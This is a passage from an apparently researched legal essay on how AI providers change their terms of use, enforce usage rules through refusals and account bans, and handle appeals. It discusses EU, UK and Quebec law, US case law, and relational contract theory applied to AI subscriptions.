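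The Commission has also proposed a Digital Fairness Act. Retail associations responded by asking lawmakers to focus on enforcement and "genuine regulatory gaps", according to EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The proposal has no binding force until Parliament and the Council adopt it, so the 1993 directive still governs amendment clauses in consumer contracts.

### The United Kingdom and Quebec

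The United Kingdom kept the substance of the 1993 directive after leaving the EU. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 repeats the directive's two items on unilateral changes and its exception for open-ended contracts where consumers get notice and are free to leave. The DSA and Article 19 do not apply there, but digital content that consumers have paid for must match its description and be of satisfactory quality after an update. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first.

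Section 11.2 of Quebec's Consumer Protection Act prohibits clauses that let a business change a contract unilaterally unless they specify which elements may change and promise written notice at least thirty days ahead. The notice must contain either the new clause alone or the amended clause with its old wording. If the change increases the consumer's obligations or reduces the business's, the consumer may cancel without penalty until thirty days after it takes effect. Except in open-ended service contracts, the business cannot reserve a power to change essential elements such as the price. A change that breaks these rules does not bind the consumer.

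Under that rule, a provider could not just send customers a link to a long policy and a summary that leaves out some of the edits. If Anthropic's lower threshold for suspending accounts fell under section 11.2, for instance, Anthropic would have to send customers in Quebec the new sentence itself.

### OpenAI's European clause, point by point

OpenAI's European amendment clause lists reasons for changing the terms, provides for notice and lets users end the contract, as the 1993 directive suggests, but each of these provisions has gaps. No court appears to have ruled on the clause, so the assessments below rely on the legal texts and the rulings about other companies.

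| Requirement | What OpenAI's terms provide | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A valid reason stated in the contract | Five examples, including changes "in the usual course of developing our Services" | Legal and safety reasons probably pass; the list as a whole is too open |
| Reasonable notice of new terms | 30 days, for materially adverse changes only | Long enough, but incomplete |
| Freedom to leave | Users may close their account at any time, normally without a refund | Adequate for free users, doubtful for subscribers |
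| Notice of harmful changes to the service | An email or in-product message giving the date | Doubtful, because the clause does not promise to mention the right to terminate |
| Announcement of significant changes under the DSA | The same 30 days' notice | Mostly met, but a change can be significant without harming the user |
| Real agreement to major changes, in Germany | Stop using the service or accept | Probably invalid |
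| Reasons and a hearing before suspension, in Germany | "Reasonable efforts" to warn of termination, and an appeal | Undecided for chatbots |

OpenAI's best defence of the clause is the exception for contracts with no fixed end, which should cover a free account. But the exception is for companies that have to give notice, and OpenAI has promised notice only of changes that materially harm the user. OpenAI also decides which changes are harmless, which weakens any reply that users don't need protection from harmless ones.

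Subscribers have a better complaint. Suppose a woman in Madrid pays for a month of ChatGPT, and ten days in, a new rule forbids the only thing she uses it for. The clause requires her to stop using ChatGPT if she disagrees, and the ordinary cancellation rule gives her no refund. If a court treats the new rule as a modification of the service, the Digital Content Directive entitles her to a refund for the remaining twenty days. OpenAI says its terms do not affect consumers' statutory rights, so she could claim the refund if she knew about it. Anthropic expressly promises such a refund in its European terms.

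In an emergency, OpenAI's clause is stricter than the directive. If OpenAI found that its model was helping people make pathogens, "security or safety reasons" would be a valid reason specified in the contract, and point 1(j) would probably not prevent OpenAI from banning that use the same day. But OpenAI promises thirty days' notice of materially adverse changes, with no exception for emergencies. It could argue that the ban harms no legitimate user, or rely on its existing prohibition of harmful activity. Anthropic's exception for legal and security reasons avoids this problem.

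The Facebook ruling may not help a suspended ChatGPT user in Germany, because the judges were weighing Facebook's business interests against its users' freedom to express opinions on a public network, and most conversations with a chatbot are private. If the ruling does apply, OpenAI's terms probably fall short, because OpenAI promises to try to warn users in advance only when it terminates an account, not when it suspends one.

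The Postbank ruling is a more serious threat to OpenAI, because the clause sets no clear limit on what the company may change. If a German court struck the clause down, OpenAI would need users' actual agreement to major changes, most simply by a click. It might also have trouble removing users who refused. The European terms let OpenAI close an account for a breach, legal compliance, a risk of harm, or a year's inactivity on a free account, but not for rejecting new terms. OpenAI would have to rely on the general law about ending open-ended contracts, or leave those users under the old terms.

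## How do usage rules bind users if no court enforces them?

An AI provider can enforce most of its conduct rules without going to court by training its model to refuse a request, limiting what an account can do, or closing the account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). But Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, knew of no model developer that had sued someone for money or an injunction for breaking its terms.

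The rulings on assent therefore protect users' right to sue better than their freedom to use a product. A customer who never agreed to an arbitration clause can still sue, because the company needs a judge to enforce the clause. The rulings help much less against a new prohibition, which the company can enforce without a judge. If the Ohio developer is right that the November policy never bound her, OpenAI could not win damages from her for breaking it, but it could still close her account. She would then have to bring a case herself, probably before an arbitrator, and do without ChatGPT in the meantime.

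### Which rules would a court enforce?

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think courts would refuse to enforce many AI usage rules even against people who had agreed to them. Their argument starts from copyright. A software company can attach conditions to its product because it owns the copyright, and a customer who ignores the conditions may infringe it. AI companies probably have no such copyright. American copyright requires a human author, which a model's output generally lacks. Model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, come from an automated training process, so Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects them either.

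That leaves contract law, but federal copyright law can override a contract that recreates the protection copyright withholds. Lawyers call this preemption, and courts disagree about how far it goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that an ordinary contract between two parties was not equivalent to a copyright. The appeals court in New York took a stricter view in 2022, when Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. The court held that Genius could not use a contract to control the copying of lyrics it did not own. In 2024 Judge Alsup, of a federal court in California, rejected similar claims by the social network X, which he thought was trying to entrench "its own private copyright system".

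On this reasoning, rules against using output to build competing models are the most vulnerable in court. Like Genius, the provider wants to control the copying of material it does not own. Such rules also restrict competition, and California law voids non-compete agreements. Henderson and Lemley add that AI companies defend their own training on other people's work as fair use, which makes it awkward for them to forbid others from doing the same. OpenAI's rule against the Ohio developer's scoring is one of these rules, so it may be among the hardest for the company to enforce.

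Limits on commercial use have a better chance of being enforced, because courts usually treat a promise to pay as outside copyright. Bans on harmful uses have the best chance. A ban on impersonating real people, for instance, protects privacy and has little to do with copying. But Henderson and Lemley expect courts to scrutinize vague bans more than specific ones.

They doubt that hacking law would help providers. The US Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that a person with lawful access to a computer system does not commit the federal hacking offence merely by breaking the owner's rules. Providers also have a reason not to sue, because if courts started enforcing online terms more strictly, website owners could use their terms to stop AI companies from collecting training data.

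Henderson and Lemley concede that the requirements for a valid online contract are low and that some terms would probably survive, especially in courts that follow *ProCD*. They also accept that a company running its own service can delete an account whether or not a court would enforce the rule. Rules also influence people who might win in court. Some machine learning researchers describe training on a competitor's output as "stealing", and one news report alleged that a prominent researcher left Google over the practice. The image generator Midjourney once told users that if their copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money". Midjourney removed the threat after researchers objected that it discouraged them from testing the product.

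They would prefer legislatures to prohibit harmful uses by statute, because legislation goes through a political process with public oversight. A company, by contrast, may enforce the terms that protect its market before those that protect the public. However, the First Amendment prevents American governments from banning much of the hate speech and disinformation that a company can ban.

This is a good argument against asking courts to enforce usage policies, but it does less to limit the providers' own power. A law against sexual deepfakes would make a provider's ban on them less important, but the provider could still close the account of a novelist or a campaign worker who had done nothing illegal. Limiting that power would take a different kind of statute, such as the European rules on how services may suspend users.

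### Models that users can download

A provider can't enforce its rules by closing accounts once it releases a model's weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without an account. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and counted usage policies for only 106 of them (21.2%).

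Most of the others came with standard open-source licences, which let people use a model for almost anything. Alibaba, for example, has published a usage policy for its Qwen models but does not mention it in the models' documentation or licences. Chae and colleagues argue that the permissive licence often overrides such a separate policy. Developers also have few practical ways to find out what people do with downloaded copies.

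Meta sent copyright notices to remove unauthorised copies of its Llama model from the internet, but gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest them, according to Henderson and Lemley. They have similar doubts about California's AI Transparency Act, which requires companies to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's labelling of AI-generated content. Revoking a licence does not stop a downloaded copy from running.

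Amendments have little effect on these users for the same reason. A developer can post stricter rules for a model it released last year, but existing copies will work as before. This protects users from arbitrary changes, but it also means that a developer cannot withdraw a model after discovering that it helps people make pathogens.

Chae and colleagues want developers to write standard usage policies into licences designed for AI models. That would at least make the rules easier to find and reduce contradictions between documents. But they accept that copyright probably does not cover model weights, so even a better licence might be hard to enforce against someone who got the model from a third party and never agreed to the terms.

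### Rules built into the model

Users of a closed service often encounter a rule as a refusal, without learning which policy, if any, the refusal comes from. Refusals do not match usage policies closely. Henderson and Lemley found that models would answer requests for medical, legal and financial advice even though their providers' terms restricted such uses. They also note that people can often get around a refusal by rephrasing the request.

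The documents that set out how a model should behave can matter more in daily use than the usage policy. Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training, while OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October. Both companies keep some firm rules but otherwise rely heavily on the model's judgement. That may lead to more sensible answers than a long list of prohibitions, but it makes it harder for users to look up what is allowed. Both companies have consulted the public about these documents but can revise them without amending their terms of use.

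Suppose the Sacramento company's provider still permits campaign letters in its terms but releases a new model that won't write them. When the provider retires the old model, the company's app stops working. The company cannot argue that it never agreed to new terms, because the terms have not changed.

Customers face such replacements fairly often. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) cites a count of 22 model retirements at three providers, with a median of 16.4 months from release to retirement.

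*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examines what providers promise about such changes in their public documents. It covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, DeepSeek and Together AI, which hosts other companies' models. No contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same, and every one reserved the provider's right to change or discontinue the service. Stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from nothing to six months, and providers put them in technical documentation, which they can edit at any time. Anthropic's promise of 60 days' notice, for instance, is not in its commercial terms.

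Facchini could compare promise and practice in two cases. OpenAI and Mistral had each promised six months' notice of a retirement but gave three. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason.

Facchini also concludes that no contract promises notice of changes. This is slightly too strong, because the study's own table lists Mistral's promise of reasonable notice before discontinuing a service. One person did all the coding, with help from a language model, and large customers may have negotiated better contracts. The main finding is still plausible, because the providers' consumer terms also give them broad rights to change the service.

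A provider can also change what users get under the same model name. Anthropic relaunched its Fable 5 model on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter but the same weights. In October Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8.

Facchini tested whether a model's behaviour changed over time by asking it how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university. In September 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average. A year later, under the same version name, the gap was €12,966, and the overall pattern of bias had changed significantly. Facchini could not establish the cause. The experiment measured bias, not refusals, but it suggests that customers cannot assume a model will behave the same way because its version name is the same.

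### Appeals against suspension

Anthropic lets banned users appeal by logging in to the closed account and filling in a form, which its safeguards team reviews. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* sets no deadline for a decision and mentions no reviewer outside the company. Banned users can delete their accounts and export their data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation.

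Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and its later editions give figures for three half-years. The last column of the table is calculated from these figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
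| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and successful appeals rose about twenty-five-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously. The totals also combine breaches of the usage policy with other grounds, such as opening an account from an unsupported country. In early 2026, there were fewer than 4% as many appeals as bans. Many of the users who did not appeal were probably spammers with no case, but some may have been innocent people who gave up, so there could be well over 42,000 mistaken bans.

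Anthropic's November policy may make appeals harder to win, because it lets the company act on suspicion.

OpenAI users can appeal an account closure through a link in the email announcing it or through an online form, according to *OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users*, an anonymous web article. The company can correct its own errors quickly. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026) records that on 5 June 2026 OpenAI found that a fault had incorrectly suspended some accounts. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026) reports that OpenAI had restored the accounts and emailed the users within three hours of starting its investigation.

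Individual cases can take longer. In October OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher, known online as log4j, for "Cyber Abuse". The researcher had used OpenAI's tools to study the software of a Samsung television at home and lost access to about $500 of credit. An OpenAI employee said publicly that the company's coding product had never banned such reverse engineering. Eleven days after the closure, OpenAI restored the account and apologised, according to a screenshot described in 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). If the employee was right, the researcher lost the account without breaking any rule. The case attracted a lot of attention online, which most suspended users cannot count on.

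On 8 November many more users reported that OpenAI had closed their accounts. Some were paying $200 a month, according to 第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026). Many of the reported closures involved shared accounts or resold access, but some users said they had done neither. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), published the same day, found no public explanation from OpenAI and repeated a guess that the company was removing offenders before its new policy took effect on the 20th. Some users said they had received no email, so they would have had no appeal link.

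### What a suspended user can claim in the United States

A wrongly suspended subscriber's most obvious claim is breach of contract. She would argue that she paid for the service and followed its rules. If the terms allow suspension on suspicion, she might also have to show that the provider had no honest grounds for it. She could reasonably ask for a refund of the unused part of her subscription and any remaining credit.

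Her larger losses may be unfinished projects, saved prompts and work promised to clients, which are much harder to recover. Providers' terms usually exclude indirect losses and cap damages, often at a small fixed sum or the fees paid over some recent months, whichever is greater. With a cap of twelve months' fees, someone paying $200 a month could recover at most $2,400, however much the lost work was worth. She could ask a judge or arbitrator to find the cap unconscionable, but that argument rarely succeeds. For most people the claim would be too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

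The provider might also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that broadly protects online services from lawsuits over content that other people supply. Courts have used it to dismiss claims by suspended social network users. How the law applies to a chatbot is less clear, because the user writes the prompts but the provider's model produces the answers.

The Ohio developer might be able to get around this defence. Henderson and Lemley cite a 2019 Ninth Circuit ruling that Section 230 does not protect a company that blocks a competitor's program for anticompetitive reasons. If OpenAI closed her account for building a substitute for ChatGPT, she could argue that the same exception applies. But she would still need a legal claim, and American companies are generally free to choose their customers. Henderson and Lemley think antitrust law is more promising against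 a condition that forbids customers to compete than against a refusal to serve them. She would therefore do better to challenge the rule than to demand her account back.

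## What does relational contract theory say about terms that keep changing?

Relational contract theorists start with agreements that nobody could complete at the start, such as those between employers and employees. They expect the terms to change and ask what the party making a change owes the other. Contract law, by contrast, usually treats an agreement as complete when the parties make it, so a company that wants to change it later needs a new agreement or an amendment clause. The theorists' answers concern both legitimacy and validity, because an amendment can break the norms of a relationship even if a court would enforce it.

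### Exchanges and relationships

The American law professor Ian Macneil began developing the theory in the 1960s. He placed real contracts on a scale between the purely discrete exchange, in which the parties have no relationship apart from the exchange itself, and the fully relational contract. His example of a discrete exchange was a driver who pays cash for petrol on a motorway she rarely uses. She and the seller can settle everything at the pump, whereas an employer and a new employee can't know what work there will be in five years. An AI subscription belongs somewhere in the middle. The customer can usually cancel it each month, but she may build her work around it, and neither side knows what the model will be able to do next year.

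*Relational Contracting in a Digital Age* (Snyder, 2005) introduces a panel discussion with Macneil and summarizes the core of his theory, which is that every transaction takes place within complex relations and can't be properly understood without considering the parts of those relations that affect it. Macneil added that starting with this context is more efficient than bringing it in later.

Macneil also argued that people in continuing relationships follow norms they may never write down. They expect flexibility because circumstances change, and reciprocity because each side joined to gain something. Another norm is solidarity, the belief that one can depend on the other party, which Macneil thought could equally well be called "trust". A further norm, restraint of power, limits what the stronger side may do with its advantage.

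Macneil (1979), in *Essays on the Nature of Contract*, imagined a hunter and a potato farmer who each measure value in their own units, which can't be converted into the other's. The hunter gives 15 pounds of meat, worth 2 units to him, for 30 pounds of potatoes worth 5, and gains 3. The farmer gives up potatoes worth 3 of his own units for meat worth 6, so he also gains 3. Macneil called these gains, which the parties share, the exchange surplus. If the hunter gets 40 pounds of potatoes for the same meat, he gains 4 and the farmer only 1. The farmer still benefits from the trade, but his gain is two thirds smaller.

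An amendment can leave a subscriber worse off without driving her away. Suppose a chatbot is worth $50 a month to someone who pays $20 for it, and a new rule forbids a use she valued at $25. Her monthly gain falls from $30 to $5, but she will probably stay because she still comes out ahead. If she accepted the change, discrete contract law gives her little basis for objecting to that loss, while a relational theorist would ask whether the provider had a good reason for the change.

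### How businesses handle changes

Research on what businesses do gave Macneil's ideas some support. In 1963 Stewart Macaulay, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, published a study based on interviews with 68 businesspeople and lawyers. Many of them planned their deals loosely and seldom consulted the contract when something went wrong. Purchasing agents, for instance, expected that they could cancel an order by paying the seller's main expenses, such as scrapped steel, although the law might also have entitled the seller to its lost profit. A company that insisted on its legal rights could lose its next order.

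Macaulay's later paper, *Elegant Models, Empirical Pictures, and the Complexities of Contract*, drew on research from countries with different economic systems. This research indicated that people in long-term relationships avoid or settle their disputes and that courts seldom apply contract law to them. Macaulay complained that legal scholars still wrote as if lawsuits were the normal case.

We can't conclude that AI providers and their users will work things out in the same way. The managers Macaulay studied knew each other and could take their business elsewhere, and a large order gave the buyer some influence. A chatbot subscriber can't call the person who wrote the usage policy. Users do have some influence when enough of them complain at once, as when OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, but this pressure helps people with popular grievances much more than it helps someone with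 an unusual project that a new rule has stopped.

### Why parties leave terms open

Charles Goetz and Robert Scott gave the theory an economic form in 1981. *The Potential Legal Value of Relational Contracts in a Time of Crisis or Uncertainty* (Heminway 2022) quotes their definition, under which a contract is relational to the extent that the parties cannot reduce important terms to "well-defined obligations". The parties may be unable to foresee what will happen, or they may foresee it but be unable to describe the right response in advance. For example, an AI provider knows that people will try to use its next model for hacking but can't yet list every request it should forbid.

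Parties often deal with this by promising "best efforts". A distributor may promise its best efforts to sell a manufacturer's product, because nobody can specify the right number of sales calls for the next ten years. Goetz and Scott thought the distributor should work as hard as it would if it owned both companies' shares of the profit. Suppose $100 of advertising would bring in $150, of which the distributor would keep $60. The distributor would lose $40 by advertising, so it would not advertise if it considered only its own share. But the two companies together would gain $50, so under the contract it should advertise.

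This reasoning supports amendment clauses. Without one, a provider would have to predict every misuse in advance or get millions of separate agreements each time it discovered a new misuse. The same reasoning also limits what the clause permits. Just because a customer lets the provider fill gaps that neither could fill at the start doesn't mean she has let it take a larger share of the benefit whenever it likes. Heminway quotes Macneil's statement that "in relational contracts the benefits and burdens are shared".

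Companies have a selfish reason to respect this limit. Heminway discusses a proposal by two contract specialists and the economist Oliver Hart, who warn that people often respond to perceived unfairness by "shading", or becoming less cooperative. They had suppliers in mind, but a chatbot user who resents a new rule might also ignore it, stop reporting faults or disguise what she is doing.

### Macneil on small print

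Macneil (1984), in *Bureaucracy and Contracts of Adhesion*, used a Scottish case to examine contracts of adhesion, which one side writes and the other doesn't read. Such contracts may seem a poor fit for a theory built around cooperation. The case concerned Mr McCutcheon, a customer of the only shipping line serving the island of Islay. He had previously signed the company's form without reading its 27 paragraphs of conditions. He thought that reading and understanding them would take half a day and make him miss the boat.

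Macneil argued that neither individual agreement nor democratic consent, the usual liberal justifications for binding people to rules, applied here. McCutcheon had not agreed to the conditions in any real sense, because he did not know what they were. The state owned the shipping company, but even the company did not claim that voters had approved its small print.

Macneil argued that people can consent to join a relationship without knowing most of its rules. They do this when they marry, enlist in the army or take a job, and liberal societies still hold them to the rules. In his view, joining is enough to bind them if society approves of that kind of relationship. He thought modern states clearly approved of large organisations that supply consumers with plenty of cheap goods, a task he called the "consumer-mission".

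Macneil compared small print to the products themselves. A buyer usually has to take a product as it comes, knows little about how it works, and is limited by its design in what she can do with it. One of his examples was the Zamboni, which can smooth a whole ice rink between periods of a hockey game but not during a timeout, so buying one largely determines when the staff will smooth the ice. Macneil considered products the most effective lawmakers and law enforcers of his time. A language model that refuses requests is an even better example than the Zamboni, because the provider can change what it refuses after the customer has started using it.

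The joining argument explains why a user might be bound by rules that change. Someone who joins a university knows that it will revise its regulations while she is there. But society can approve of universities without approving of every regulation, and Macneil did not think that joining was enough to justify every rule. He distinguished a company's mission, which is to supply consumers, from its motives, which include profit, power and growth. Where the two diverge, he thought, public intervention deserves consideration. On this view, a limit on each subscriber's computing use is easy to defend because it helps keep the service cheap. A ban on using output to build competing models is harder to defend because it protects the provider from competition that might make AI cheaper.

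Macneil was cautious about intervention. Regulators are bureaucracies too and can stray from their missions, so he wanted to know whether a company could "still deliver the goods" once officials had interfered with its contracts. In some cases, he preferred courts to treat a term as if the company had never inserted it and fill the gap in the usual way. For an amendment, this could mean keeping the old rule.

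### Relationships with millions of users

In *Relational Contracts of Adhesion* (2018), the law professor David Hoffman considered small print that tells customers how to behave. He called it "precatory", meaning that it expresses a wish, because companies rarely expect to enforce it in court. One of his examples was the streaming service HBO Go, whose terms ran to more than 7,100 words. Among other things, subscribers promised not to link to any part of the service or distribute any of it over a local network. Hoffman thought HBO would never sue an ordinary customer for breaking these promises, and that hardly anyone who read them would behave differently.

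Hoffman found that some newer companies took more care with their terms. Lawyers for sharing-economy businesses, such as marketplaces that connect users with one another, told him they had written terms that users might actually follow. These terms drew on the company's brand and gave up some of the usual legal defences. Hoffman suggested that these might be a new type of contract, with features of both mass-market small print and long-term deals.

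AI usage policies contain similar appeals. Anthropic is unlikely to sue anyone for being cruel to Claude, but it may hope that its rule discourages cruelty. Hoffman's evidence comes largely from the people who drafted the terms, so it shows what companies intended better than what users did. Still, a company that asks for cooperation in a friendly tone gives users a reason to expect cooperation in return. If users then object to a change and the company relies on the strict wording of its amendment clause, it looks inconsistent.

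In *A Contractual Approach To Social Media Governance* (2024), Gilad Mills went further and derived legal duties from the theory. He argues that social media users and platforms depend on each other. Users supply posts, personal data and attention, while the platform distributes and moderates what they write. The two sides could not agree on complete rules in advance. For example, Facebook began removing false claims about Covid-19 that could lead to physical harm in early 2020, and it kept revising which claims it removed as health authorities' advice changed. Mills sees this as the kind of adjustment a relational contract needs. The policy also led users to expect Facebook to protect them from such claims.

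Mills derives duties of fairness and diligence. Fairness demands more than good faith, which lets each side pursue its own interests within limits, but less than loyalty, which requires a trustee to put the other person's interests first. Under this duty, a platform may seek profit but must balance its interests against its users' and avoid harming them disproportionately. Diligence requires setting up competent systems and applying the rules consistently. Mills would let users sue a platform that imposed one-sided policies arbitrarily or interpreted its hate speech rules inconsistently.

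He bases these duties on platforms' public promises to moderate as well as they can, which he treats as best-efforts commitments. His main precedent is *Bloor v. Falstaff*, a 1979 case about a brewer that had promised to use its best efforts to promote a brand of beer. The court accepted that the brewer could give reasonable weight to its own interests, but held that it had broken its promise by neglecting the brand while sales collapsed.

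Mills calls his approach "relational contracting en masse". He thinks obligations can arise from a platform's relationships with each user, with its users as a group, and with the public. He suggests that courts might even imagine the network or the public as a party to the contract. These interests can conflict, as when a new rule protects most users but ruins one person's business. Mills accepts that the duty to avoid disproportionate harm could sometimes favour that person over the group.

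He considers Hoffman's new label unnecessary because Macaulay had already studied standard forms in 1963. But the businesses Macaulay studied often sent each other contradictory forms, so neither side had simply accepted the other's terms. A social media user has no form of her own to send back, and Hoffman's label is useful because it marks that difference.

The argument needs some changes to fit AI. Most chatbot users don't entertain each other or attract an audience for the company, so they are less like partners in a network. But many of them pay, and some let the provider train on their conversations. A subscriber who has built her business on a model may depend on it more than most people depend on a social media account.

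### Good faith in English courts

American courts have rarely adopted the theory by name. Mills cites a New York case from 2017 in which the judges discussed relational contracts but then relied on ordinary contract doctrine. English judges have used the idea more openly, even though English law has no general duty to perform contracts in good faith.

The leading case is *Yam Seng v International Trade Corporation* (2013), about a distributor of Manchester United toiletries. The supplier had given the distributor false information, including about the goods' retail price in Singapore. Mr Justice Leggatt held that a court could imply a duty of good faith into a commercial contract if the parties' presumed intentions supported it. He thought such a duty might be particularly suitable for long-term distribution agreements, franchises and joint ventures, because they depend on trust and communication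 that the written terms don't fully cover. He found that the supplier had broken the duty by knowingly misleading the distributor.

In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser applied this reasoning to standard contracts between very unequal parties. About 550 claimants, most of whom had run local post offices, sued over shortfalls in their accounts that they blamed on Horizon, the Post Office's computer system. Fraser held that their contracts were relational and contained a duty of good faith. The features he looked for included an intention to work together for a long time, a high degree of trust, and a substantial investment by at least one side. The duty could not arise if the contract expressly excluded it. Among other things, he held that the Post Office could not suspend a branch manager arbitrarily or irrationally.

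Most AI subscribers would struggle to meet this test because they can usually cancel at the end of the month, whereas many of the branch managers had put their savings into their shops. A company that has spent a year building a product on one provider's model would have a better case, unless its contract ruled out the duty.

Another line of cases may be more useful, because it applies to contractual discretion in general. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), a ship's engineer disappeared at sea. His contract entitled his widow to a death benefit unless, in the company's opinion, his own wilful act had caused his death. BP concluded that he had killed himself and refused to pay. The UK Supreme Court ruled for the widow by three votes to two. The majority held that a company using such a power must consider the relevant matters, ignore irrelevant ones and come to a conclusion that a reasonable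 decision-maker could reach. They found that BP did not have strong enough evidence to conclude that he had killed himself.

English courts have applied a similar but looser limit to powers to change contract terms. In *Paragon Finance v Nash* (2001), the Court of Appeal held that a mortgage lender could not use its power to vary interest rates dishonestly, arbitrarily or for an improper purpose. The borrowers still lost because the lender had raised its rates in response to its financial difficulties, which was a genuine commercial reason. The same limit would probably apply to an AI provider's amendment clause, but most providers could point to a commercial reason for a new rule.

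### Objections to the relational view

It may seem odd to say that a provider has a relationship with each of its hundreds of millions of users, since it knows hardly any of them personally. Mills could reply that a provider can foresee that a sudden ban will interrupt a user's work without knowing her name. He also points to insurance and housing, where the scholar Jay Feinman thinks courts have developed rules much like Macneil's norms without using his vocabulary. This is a good argument for general duties, such as giving warning. It is a weaker argument for individual adjustments like those Macaulay's managers made over the telephone, because a provider could hardly offer them to everyone.

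Many users also pay nothing. Mills answers that they provide data and attention instead, which is convincing for users of a social network funded by advertising, but less so for someone who uses a free chatbot twice a month and refuses to let the company train on her conversations. Relational theorists don't have to treat her like a subscriber, though, because Macneil's scale allows for weaker duties in weaker relationships. The company might owe her an honest explanation of a change but no compensation.

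Vagueness is a more serious problem, as some scholars who accept the theory admit. Snyder points out that knowing more about a relationship doesn't tell a judge how to decide the case. Gathering the information also costs money, and people may prefer a predictable rule to the fairest possible result. He suggests that parties in a complex relationship might choose formal rules for that reason. Mills proposes a "platform judgment rule" to reduce the risk of judges interfering too much. Courts would leave a platform's decision alone if it was informed, unbiased and made in good faith. They would also generally prefer ordering a platform to change a practice to awarding damages.

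That would protect providers from unpredictable judgments, but it wouldn't tell users much about their legal position. Someone deciding whether to build on a model can plan more easily around a law that requires thirty days' notice, as Quebec's does, than around a promise that a judge will later balance everyone's interests.

The last difficulty is unequal power, which Macneil and Mills both accept can exist in relational contracts. Robert Gordon, an American legal historian, warned that an initial imbalance could become "persistent domination on one side and dependence on the other". Mills replies that the norms forbid the stronger side to exploit its position. But the stronger side also writes the contract, and Rachel Arnow-Richman, an employment law scholar who took part in Snyder's panel, observed that written documents let employers disclaim obligations that arise outside them. AI providers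 can do the same by reserving broad discretion in their terms. Arnow-Richman proposed that courts first interpret a document within the relationship and only then decide how strictly to apply it. Unless a court is willing to do this, the norm against exploiting power is mainly a standard for criticising the provider.

### A ban on tools that subscribers rely on

Suppose a translator in Leeds pays a flat monthly fee for an AI model. She has spent three months organising her work around a third-party agent that logs in through her subscription and prepares drafts overnight. The provider then discovers that agents use far more computing power than people do, and bans agents from its subscriptions. Anthropic's restrictions on tools such as OpenClaw in early 2026 raised a similar issue.

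A relational theorist would not expect the provider to allow agents forever. The provider probably set the fee for people who type their own questions, and subscribers who run agents all night take a much larger share of the benefit for the same price. Restraint and reciprocity apply to customers too. If the provider had to keep serving those subscribers at a loss, it might raise the price for everyone.

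The provider's obligations to the translator depend on what it led her to expect. If it had advertised the agent, or had known about such tools for months and said nothing, she had good reason to think she could use it. In that case, the provider should tell her openly that the rule is changing, explain why, and give her time to move her work. It should also offer her a way to pay for the extra computing, or a refund if she leaves, and not punish her for using the agent earlier. She could expect less if she had chosen a tool that disguised itself as the provider's own software, though she might not have known this.

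Goetz and Scott's test can help with the timing. Suppose an immediate ban would save the provider $60,000 but cost its subscribers $100,000 in interrupted work, while waiting sixty days would reduce the saving to $45,000 and the subscribers' losses to $15,000. If the provider considered only its own savings, it would ban the tools immediately. If it also had to bear the subscribers' losses, it would lose $40,000 by banning them immediately and gain $30,000 by waiting, so it should wait. A real provider could only estimate these losses, but it could check its records for how many subscribers used such tools and ask some of them how long they needed.

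By this standard, Anthropic's decision to let OpenClaw users pay by usage was a reasonable way to share the cost, although the price may have been too high for some. The order of events is harder to defend. The need to stop disguised software might justify a quick block, but it doesn't explain why subscribers then reportedly waited almost six weeks for an explicit rule.

The translator would probably lose if she sued her provider in an English court on these grounds. Three months' preparation is a modest investment, and a subscription she can cancel every month is not much like the contracts in *Bates*. Under *Paragon*, a shortage of computing power would count as a genuine commercial reason. Her chances would be better if she could show that the provider had falsely claimed a shortage to push customers towards its own agent.

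## Do notice and the freedom to leave amount to consent?

A provider can also answer the translator in Leeds without any theory of relationships. When she signed up, she agreed that the terms could change. The provider told her about the ban on agents, and she could cancel. If she stayed, she consented, so she has no grounds for complaint.

Each part of this argument makes up for a weakness in the others. The user's original agreement covered no particular rule, but she learned the rule from the notice. Although she had no say in the wording, she could refuse the rule by leaving. American courts use similar reasoning when they look for notice and continued use. But here consent has to give the provider a right to make rules for her, which is more than making a contract enforceable.

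### Blanket assent and the sealed envelope

In 1960, the American law professor Karl Llewellyn gave the best-known defence of unread terms. He conceded that a customer does not agree to the individual clauses of a standard form, but argued that she does agree to the general type of deal and the few terms she has "dickered" over, such as the price. He argued that she also gives a "blanket assent" to the remaining terms, provided they are not unreasonable or indecent and do not "alter or eviscerate the reasonable meaning of the dickered terms".

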